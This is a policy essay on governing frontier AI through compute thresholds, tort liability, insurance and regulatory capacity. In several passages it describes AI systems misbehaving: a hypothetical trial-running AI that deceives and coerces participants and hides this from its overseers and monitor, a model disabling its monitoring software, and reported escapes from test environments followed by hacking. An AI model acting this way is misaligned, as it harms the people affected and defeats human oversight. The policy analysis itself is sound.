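California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Heim and Koessler argued that, other things being equal, stricter duties should come with a higher threshold, but the EU combines the lower threshold with heavier duties. This combination is easier to defend because developers can rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold is covered.

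The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts both integer and floating-point operations. The AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, so a model trained with integer arithmetic might escape the EU's presumption, though the Commission could still designate it.

The state laws also use the $500 million revenue test for their heavier duties. The Carnegie Endowment explains that California wanted to cover the largest developers and the models most likely to cause a catastrophe while sparing smaller companies. The compute threshold already excludes most small companies, so the revenue test mainly helps those that can pay for an enormous training run but do not yet sell much.

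Some of those companies are small only in revenue. A start-up that had raised $3 billion and spent $1 billion of it on training, but sold nothing, would have only the lighter duties. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that first passed $500 million in 2026 would not take on the heavier duties until January 2027.

New York's original RAISE Act would have treated that start-up as a large developer. According to Alston & Bird, the version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 applied to companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A frontier model was one whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The act also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller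 one with similar capabilities.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul thought the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced the spending test for large developers with California's revenue test. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, Morrison Foerster expected this change to make it easier to comply in several states. The amendments also removed the cost and distillation tests for models, which the National Law Review had expected to survive. The New York State Senate repealed the old article and wrote a definition of frontier models that depends on compute and has no cost test.

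New York slightly widened its definition by dropping the cost test, because a model trained with just over 10^26 operations would, on Heim and Koessler's estimate, have cost too little for the original act to cover. It also dropped the distillation test, a more important change that narrowed the definition. A company that distils a very large model into a small one that keeps much of its ability would now probably owe no transparency report for the small model in any of the three states.

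| Law | Training compute | Additional test | Other ways to cover a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None, but the developer can rebut the presumption | Designation by the Commission |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | None in the definitions |
| RAISE Act as first signed | More than 10^26 operations | Compute cost above $100 million | Distillation |
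| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations | Compute cost above $100 million | Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million |

California's legislature knew that its threshold might miss some models. It stated in SB 53 that those from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need another law. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the Department of Technology can only advise on the law's scope, so the legislature has to make any change itself. New York's new office will publish recommendations each year from January 2028.

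The European Commission can act faster because the AI Act lets it amend the threshold through secondary legislation. Under Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the Commission should adjust the figure as algorithms and hardware improve and add tests of capability. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk.

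### What goes into the total

Two companies could train identical models and report different compute totals, because there is no agreed standard for what to include. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on a broad set of data. They point out that researchers derived the scaling laws from pre-training, and that remeasuring compute for every fine-tuned version would be a heavy burden. Fine-tuning also usually added only about 1% to the total, and the largest addition they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. But those figures date from 2024, and developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning.

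Neither the EU nor the states followed this advice. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission avoids some of the repeated measurement by treating everything a developer does to a model after pre-training as further development of the same model.

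According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, an outside company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the worked example, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Ordinary business customers who fine-tune a model will use far less.

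Synthetic data, which a model generates for use in training, also counts in the EU unless it is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computing for all 100. But the Commission lets developers leave out:

- tests and red-teaming that do not improve the model;
- failed experiments that only teach the staff something;
- the training of a larger "parent" model that the developer then distils;
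- the training of helper models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that exemptions like the one for parent models invite manipulation. They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported direct costs of less than $6 million for DeepSeek-V3 but left out the cost of the more powerful model from which it had distilled some of V3's abilities. Under the EU's rules, if a company used 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a parent model and 8 × 10^24 on a distilled one, the distilled model would fall below the threshold. Casper and colleagues would count both amounts, along with the compute used on abandoned versions of the model.

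Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the threshold does not discourage safety work. The Commission exempts testing but counts training that changes the model's parameters, whatever its purpose. Casper and colleagues would also exempt open models that a developer obtains free from someone else. A developer's own recent open releases might still have to count, since the developer could otherwise publish a half-trained model, download it and restart the total from zero.

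Heim and Koessler were less worried about these details. They recommended the counting method of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, even though Casper and colleagues consider it full of loopholes. Compute for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, so a dispute over a factor of two amounted to only six months of growth. This argument works well for leading developers, whose largest models will soon be far above the threshold under any method, but poorly for a company that distils its models or deliberately stops just short of the threshold.

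SB 53 leaves some of these questions open, because its definition does not mention synthetic data, abandoned runs or parent models. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for training and another 2 × 10^25 to generate private training data. The Commission's method counts both, and the total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above California's threshold. If a California court counted only training, the model would not be a frontier model.

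## The case for making developers pay for harm

A developer that stops training just short of 10^26 operations falls outside SB 53, but the people its model injures can still sue. Tort law covers risky activities by default, without a compute threshold or a new statute. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who advises legislators on AI bills, proposes making tort law the main way to govern frontier AI, with regulation and subsidies where it falls short.

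### Risks that fall on strangers

A customer who gets bad results from an AI system can switch to a competitor or demand a refund, so developers already have some reason to protect their customers. A hospital has no such leverage if a stranger uses the system to attack its network. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) bases much of its argument on these third-party harms. Developers and their customers benefit from a powerful model, while people who never dealt with either bear part of the risk.

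In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil imagined a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. If all 8 billion people would die, and each life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use, the loss is $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that loss has an expected cost of $80 billion. The bet is therefore good for the company and bad for everyone else, though the odds are invented and the calculation ignores future generations. Weil wants the company to be as careful as it would be if it owned the world.

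Economists often recommend taxing an externality. Weil favours a tax on carbon because every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular tonne. He thinks a tax would suit AI less well. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so officials would struggle to set the tax, and an injured person can often identify the system that did the damage.

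Liability also requires less of officials, because the developer has to work out which precautions to take. The company might run more tests, restrict access to the model, or wait six months for better tools for inspecting the model's internals. If it finds a cheaper safeguard, it can adopt it without waiting for an agency to amend a rule.

Weil also argues that legislators can make companies pay for the injuries their models cause without first settling how dangerous AI is, a question on which experts sharply disagree. This argument is convincing for ordinary accidents but less so for catastrophes, because Weil's plan requires courts to put a price on disasters that have not happened.

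Critics worry that heavy liability would slow innovation. Weil replies that it should discourage a model only when the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit. But because some of AI's benefits go to people who never pay the developer, a company that paid for all the harm might be too cautious. Weil would correct this with grants, tax credits and prizes for useful work rather than by excusing developers from paying for harm, which rewards careless and careful projects alike.

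### What an injured person must prove today

Negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2026). Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty, breached it, and caused them damage by doing so. Each state's courts develop their own tort law, so the details vary.

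Developers have a broad duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property, whether or not those people are customers. The duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm. If a careless developer released an AI sales agent that defrauded a shopper, Ramakrishnan thinks the shopper could not recover damages from anyone under current negligence law. He thinks courts should extend the duty to cover conduct by a model that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

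A developer breaches the duty when it fails to take reasonable care. In 1947 the federal judge Learned Hand put the question as a comparison of costs. A defendant is careless if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

In the earlier example, a month of testing cost $50 million and was worth $200 million to society, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent under Hand's test. The test counts the whole loss, not just the company's share, so negligence law already corrects part of the externality.

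However, courts usually apply the test to a specific precaution and seldom to the activity itself. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, Weil points out, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger or a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether the developer used well-established safety techniques and not whether it should have built such a poorly understood system at all. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a company that runs all the standard tests before releasing a model, which someone then tricks into operating a huge internet scam. The company would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

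Statutes and industry customs help courts decide what counts as reasonable. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts often treat breaking a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and that ignoring industry standards also counts heavily against a defendant. Obeying the rules does not guarantee that a defendant will win, unless the legislature has created a safe harbor.

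The plaintiff must then show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and was a foreseeable result of it. This is hard when a criminal uses the model. Courts increasingly hold that a third party's misuse breaks the chain of causation only if the defendant could not have foreseen it, and AI companies have made misuse easier to foresee by warning about it. OpenAI, Ramakrishnan notes, reported in June 2026 that one of its models could give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, so it would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. But some courts have shielded gun makers from liability for foreseeable shootings, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over AI too. Victims may also never learn that AI was involved, for example when a criminal uses it to help steal a bank password.

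Finally, someone must have suffered damage that the law recognises. A model that spreads political falsehoods may harm a whole country without giving any one voter a claim. People also cannot sue merely because a company exposed them to a small chance of death.

In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a scenario in which researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. They thought the developer might be liable for careless containment. A similar escape happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI model got out of a test environment and hacked another company's database, according to Ramakrishnan. Under negligence law, the injured company would still have to identify what OpenAI should have done differently.

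Product liability might spare some plaintiffs from having to prove negligence. It covers injuries from defective products and is strict when an item departs from its intended design, as when one bottle in a batch explodes. A harmful model rarely fits that description, because every copy works the same way. The complaint is usually about the design itself. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that since 1998, influential guidance for judges has tested designs by weighing their risks against their usefulness, much as negligence law does.

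It is also unclear whether an AI model counts as a product. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, and Ramakrishnan adds that product liability would miss many harms from stolen weights, open releases and models that a company uses only internally. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, offers states a template bill that would classify AI as a product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would let people sue AI developers under similar principles.

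### Liability without carelessness

The law already imposes strict liability for a few "abnormally dangerous" activities. People who blast rock with dynamite or keep tigers must pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were. Weil would put frontier AI development in the same category.

Judges could impose strict liability on frontier AI developers without new legislation. In deciding whether an activity warrants it, they consider how great the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how common and valuable the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought frontier AI could conceivably qualify, because only a handful of firms develop it and the risks may become unusually large. But courts rarely add to the list of activities subject to strict liability, and they usually decline to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control. A legislature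 could act more quickly and clearly, and it could announce the rule before the first accident, while companies still had time to adjust.

Weil's strongest argument for strict liability is that it encourages developers to invent new precautions. Under negligence, a developer that follows established practice is mostly safe from lawsuits and gains little by looking for something better. Under strict liability, every accident it prevents saves it money, so it has a reason to pay for safety research. Courts would also not have to decide what reasonable care means for a technology that few judges understand. Plaintiffs would still have to prove that the model caused their injuries.

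Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports that many scholars favour strict liability because AI's inner workings are so hard to inspect that victims may be unable to prove fault. However, he thinks the usual theory is biased towards strict liability. Ramakrishnan would address this problem within negligence law. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for example by urging a child towards suicide, a jury could find the developer careless without further evidence. He fears that a general rule of strict liability would discourage developers from offering useful abilities that a few people might abuse. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, favour different rules for different kinds of AI harm.

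Some bills apply strict liability more narrowly. Rhode Island's SB 358, which Weil helped design, covers wrongs that an AI model commits without being told to. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals strangers' identities and hides the evidence. The original developer would have to pay if a victim proved that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. Many torts depend on intent, so the bill would let a court presume that the agent had whatever intent the court would infer from the same behaviour in a person, unless the developer rebutted the presumption.

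The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises another model bill, which makes frontier developers strictly liable only for catastrophes. A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are powerful enough to cause such harm. Heim and Koessler advised against using compute in tort law in this way. A developer that published its weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those from modified versions. It could not use contracts to pass the cost to smaller companies.

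The bill would help the victims of a $2 billion disaster, because a large developer could pay them. It would help much less after a $2 trillion disaster, because the developer would be bankrupt by the time anyone could sue.

### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

A company that cannot pay the damages a court would award is "judgment-proof". If each life is valued at $10 million, a model that killed a million people would cause a loss of $10 trillion, far more than any developer could pay. Once the likely damages exceed everything a company owns, it loses nothing more if the disaster is ten times worse, or if the disaster causes human extinction and leaves nobody to sue.

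Weil's solution is to make companies pay punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It conceals this from its human overseers and from an AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary compensation would total $10 million. The court also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Weil would therefore award each participant another $20 million in punitive damages.

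Current law is an obstacle to such awards. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensation. In this example they are 200 times the compensation. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* adds that no precedent bases punitive damages on harm that never occurred. He thinks courts have the power to change this doctrine but that legislation is more likely to succeed. Legislation could also partly address the windfall for the participants. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, considered diverting part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety.

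The size of the award should also depend on how likely the smaller accident was. Take the company whose model carries an expected cost of $80 billion, and suppose, again with an invented figure, that it has a 1% chance of causing a related accident that the company could compensate. The company escapes payment 99 times out of 100. For its expected payment to equal the risk it creates, the award after the accident must be

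$80 billion ÷ 0.01 = $8 trillion

The clinical trial example leaves out this step. An award of $2 billion matches the expected cost of the catastrophe only if the accident was certain to happen. If the accident had a 10% chance of happening, the company would have expected to pay $200 million, and the award would have to be $20 billion to match the expected cost.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a general formula for the punitive damages due to one plaintiff:

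S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected cost of the disasters too large to compensate, which is $80 billion here. CP is the plaintiff's actual loss, and CT is all the compensable harm that the company should have expected to cause. If the accident has a 1% chance of happening and would cause one person $10 million in harm, CT is $100,000 and CP ÷ CT is 100. Leaving out the last term, multiplying N by 100 again gives an award of $8 trillion.

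The formula makes it hard for a company to save money by preventing only the small accident. If the company halved the chance of the accident to 0.5% and left the risk of extinction unchanged, the award would double to $16 trillion, so the expected payment would remain $80 billion. If it halved the risk of extinction, the expected payment would fall to $40 billion. But a company that eliminated small accidents altogether would never face the punitive damages, however dangerous its model remained.

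The last term accounts for the link between the two risks. EP measures how much the precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average for all the compensable harm. Suppose the model causes two kinds of accident with equal expected costs. In one kind, it deceives its overseers, and precautions that halve these accidents also halve the risk of extinction, so EP is 1. In the other, it gets drug doses wrong, and halving those errors reduces the risk of extinction by only 10%, so EP is 0.2. The average is 0.6. The deception cases would then account for about $67 billion of the $80 billion, and the dosing cases for about $13 billion.

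Without this adjustment, a company would have as much reason to buy a better dosage checker as to find out why its model lies. In a reply to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledged that liability could push companies to eliminate the warning signs without doing much about the catastrophe, and said the formula should therefore give heavy weight to how closely the two are linked. But the formula compares accidents only with one another, so if every kind were weakly linked to extinction, companies would still owe the full $80 billion, even though preventing those accidents would do little to reduce the risk of extinction.

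Juries would have to estimate all of this with the help of expert witnesses. Weil would have them judge the risk from what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the model. For each way the model might cause a disaster, researchers could test whether it is capable of doing so and how likely it would be to do it. Weil accepts that the estimates would be rough, but he argued in an AXRP interview that errors matter little as long as juries do not consistently guess too high or too low, because a developer responds to the award it expects on average.

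### Insurance before deployment

No developer could pay $8 trillion. Suppose the company in the example is worth $500 billion. That is the most it can lose after the accident, so a 1% chance of the accident gives it an expected payment of $5 billion, while the expected harm to the world is $80 billion. Punitive damages charge the company for the risk of catastrophe after a near miss instead of after the catastrophe itself, but it could not pay the full damages in either case.

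Weil would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance before they train or deploy an advanced system. The required coverage would rise with the dangerous capabilities the developer expects before training and those that tests find before deployment. A company could insure itself if investors gave it enough capital. Otherwise it would have to persuade an insurer to sell it a policy it could afford, probably by showing that its system was safe. It would pay the premium whether or not anything went wrong, so it would start paying for the risk at once.

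The insurance requirement also brings in someone more cautious than the developer. An executive who dismisses the risk of catastrophe will not fear a lawsuit over one, but an insurer loses money if it underestimates the danger. Weil prefers this to a licensing office that can only approve or reject a model. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and set the required coverage accordingly, and the price of the policy would help determine whether the model was worth deploying.

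Even if insurers agree to take part, they may not offer enough cover. In the same interview, Weil said that existing policies tend to cover no more than about $10 billion, although he had assumed in his paper that companies could insure against losses of up to $1 trillion. He would start with a low limit and raise it for any company that showed it could buy more cover. But $1 trillion is still only an eighth of the award in the example. If regulators insisted on full coverage, the company could not deploy its model. Weil would probably accept that, because he wants a developer that sees a one-in-a-million chance of extinction to wait until it knows how to reduce the risk.

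The plan works better when small accidents are common. If the company expected 100 related accidents instead of a 1% chance of one, it could spread the $80 billion over them at $800 million each. By Weil's rule of thumb, if there are 1,000 warning accidents for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. That loss is about $10 billion today, so they could cover a $10 trillion disaster, but only a $100 billion one if there were ten warning accidents per catastrophe. He concedes that if warning accidents turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release.

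The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance but caps their liability, so the public bears the cost of the worst accidents. Weil rejects a cap for AI because, he argues, regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. A cap would remove the developer's reason to worry about the disasters that rules cannot prevent.

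Weil does not expect liability to solve every problem. A developer could speed up a dangerous race by publishing a model that its rivals learn from, and no court would hold it responsible for a rival's later accident. Foreign governments may steal weights that no private company could protect, so he would accept some security rules and direct government help. Companies also have too little reason to pay for safety research that benefits their competitors, so Weil would support it with prizes and public funding. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would extend liability itself by making frontier firms share the cost of one another's catastrophes. A company that found a better way to control its models would then gain by giving it to its rivals.

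## The case for building government expertise and powers

Transparency duties, compute thresholds and liability all depend on what the state knows and can do. Incident reports are useful only if someone who reads them understands them, and a compute threshold needs someone who can tell whether a developer has counted its compute honestly. Weil's insurance requirement would need a regulator who can estimate the worst harm a model could do. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, proposed stronger regulatory capacity as one remedy for laws that might otherwise fall behind the technology.

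Suppose a developer tells California's Office of Emergency Services that one of its models has switched off the software that monitors it. Officials first need staff who understand the report and enough computing power to run their own tests. They also need access to the model and to records of what it did, because otherwise they have only the company's account. Without a standard for how reliable monitoring must be, the company can reply that it broke no rule. If the company refuses to fix the problem, officials need the authority to stop the model.

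A government can have some of these capacities without the others. In 2026 the US government had testers who could not require a test. It also shut off two models worldwide without publicly explaining the danger.

### What the existing institutions can do

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to CSIS, CAISI has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The tests focus on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The agreements are voluntary, so CAISI cannot require a test or delay a release because of the results.

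CAISI is also very small, with a budget of $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, that is enough for 40 people and no computing. The budget is about a seventh of what Heim and Koessler estimated a single training run of 10^26 operations would cost. The center's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now acting director. By August, Congress was asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed.

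Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's. It can afford many more tests, but it also depends on companies to agree to them. When Caputo wrote in early 2025, the British government had promised a bill on frontier AI that year, but it has not passed one.

The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and tell a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million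 per violation under California's SB 53.

Regulators still need staff to use these powers. Caputo asked how the AI Office would divide its "scarce resources" when the law leaves unclear which models are general-purpose and whether officials must evaluate them all. He expected the threshold of 10^25 FLOP to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives officials a clear cutoff. An understaffed office could easily rely on that initial filter alone to decide which models deserve attention.

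SB 53 lets California's OES review reports but gives it none of these powers. The law also created a consortium to develop CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). The state is still looking for ways to fund CalCompute.

| | Access to models and information | Binding standards | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
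| CAISI | Voluntary agreements with five developers | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and evaluate models | Enforces the AI Act | Yes, within the EU market |
| California OES | Receives reports but cannot inspect | No | No |

Even a well-staffed agency would find some tests hard to design. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Older tests might check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, so an agent could pass despite making a serious mistake along the way. To catch such mistakes, testers need a record of every step the agent took. If the agent did the work inside the company, access to the finished model alone would not give them that record.

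### Federal policy after Mythos

Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model in April 2026 led the White House, for the first time under President Trump, to consider government review of models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that future models with serious security implications should reach the public only "after they've been proven safe", according to CSIS.

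The plan soon became weaker. A draft order in May reportedly proposed a voluntary 90-day review period. The administration withdrew it after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, urged him to reconsider, according to a Politico report cited by King & Spalding. Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May and said he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China, PBS News reported.

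The order he signed on 2 June shortened the review to at most 30 days and applies only to "covered frontier models". According to the order's text on the White House website, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Testing what a model can do avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold. But a model with modest hacking skills would not qualify even if it gave expert help with a pathogen.

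A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies, give officials access to it and work with them to choose the first outside users. The administration finished the detailed framework by the start of August, but it was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even say who took part. OpenAI chose to announce that it had submitted its Astra model. If another company stayed silent, the public could not tell whether its model had passed, failed or never been tested.

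Ten days after signing an order that ruled out compulsory licensing, the administration imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's 12 June letter to the company, which required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. A US company had reportedly told officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities.

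In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no specific details of the concern. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for every customer. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after a security review with Anthropic, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

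The government's legal authority for the directive was doubtful. Mayer Brown noted that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had supported the view that using software remotely is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

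The administration returned to voluntary measures in September, after several AI systems had escaped their developers' control. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "tremendous self-policing", and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

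The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has taken a more forceful approach using its existing powers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

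The FTC can compel companies to produce evidence, which CAISI cannot do. But its authority here concerns unfair and deceptive practices, so it is better suited to a case against a company that misled customers about its safeguards than to one against a company that honestly disclosed a dangerous model. The inquiry also does not give the government a general standard for deciding when a model is safe enough to release.

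### California's recommendations

Governor Newsom's executive order of September 2026 gave outside experts two months to propose changes to California's AI safety laws. According to TheWrap, the ideas he asked them to consider included placing independent verifiers inside AI companies, requiring a tested "kill switch", and making developers report losses of control like the July attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

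The experts were Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Gillian Hadfield and Jason Goldman. California's Government Operations Agency consulted them and OES before writing *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom released on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) and a fuller account by CalMatters set out the recommendations:

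- **Standards:** The state would set baseline rules for safety, security and transparency, with reference to national and international standards.
- **Testing:** Independent organisations licensed by the state would test models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could revoke their licences and might assign them to developers itself.
- **Incidents:** Developers would report more kinds of incident, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical ones.
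- **Whistleblowers:** Protection would extend to contractors and former employees.
- **Shutdown:** Large developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.
- **AI that builds AI:** Developers would disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. The state could cap recursive self-improvement.
- **Public computing:** A surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors would fund CalCompute.

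California's new deadline for incident reports would be shorter than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow. If a developer discovered a critical incident on 1 March, officials would hear about it by 3 March instead of 16 March. The wider definition may matter more, because a shorter deadline has no effect on escapes that developers don't have to report.

The cap on AI that builds AI would be harder to enforce. The governor's office describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input", so a company could have one engineer approve each step and argue that the cap did not apply. The disclosure rule would help because officials could see whether the company was using more computing for automated research, even if people were nominally in charge. Officials would need enough expertise to judge whether those people were making real decisions.

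UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying an Anadolu Agency report, explains how a shutdown order would work. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model, and would have to choose the least restrictive measure that could remove the threat. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would lift the order once the danger had passed, and OES would investigate the incident.

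Accounts differ on which companies the recommendations would cover. The governor's office says the baseline standards would apply to all AI companies, while UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models. The report deals only with catastrophic risk and does not cover discrimination, job losses or harm to children's mental health.

None of this is law yet, and California cannot order such a shutdown unless the legislature creates that power. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Becerra supported wider incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

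### Slow agencies, industry influence and too much power

Critics of regulation doubt that public agencies can keep up with AI. The Townhall opinion article *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) argues that a voluntary accord shaped with industry is better than years of rulemaking by slow-moving officials. The turnover at CAISI partly supports this objection. A company can replace a head of testing in weeks and pay far more than a government department can.

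But the government sometimes acted quickly in 2026. It finished its testing framework within about 60 days of the June order, even though several agencies had to agree, while the signatories of the September accord gave themselves about three months just to hire an auditor. Agencies seem to move quickly when the president sets a deadline, but they also need experienced testers, which a deadline can't provide.

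Under a voluntary accord, companies also can't be sure that their rivals are complying. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. It called on developers to work together on common standards and did not specifically propose a government inspector, but an agency with access to every company could tell them whether their rivals were following the same rules.

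Industry influence is a more serious problem, because officials need the companies' knowledge and may later want to work for them. Critics told the Associated Press that moving CAISI closer to the White House could lead officials to alter or soften its findings to please the technology industry. The reported reversal over the 90-day review shows how much influence one well-connected investor may have.

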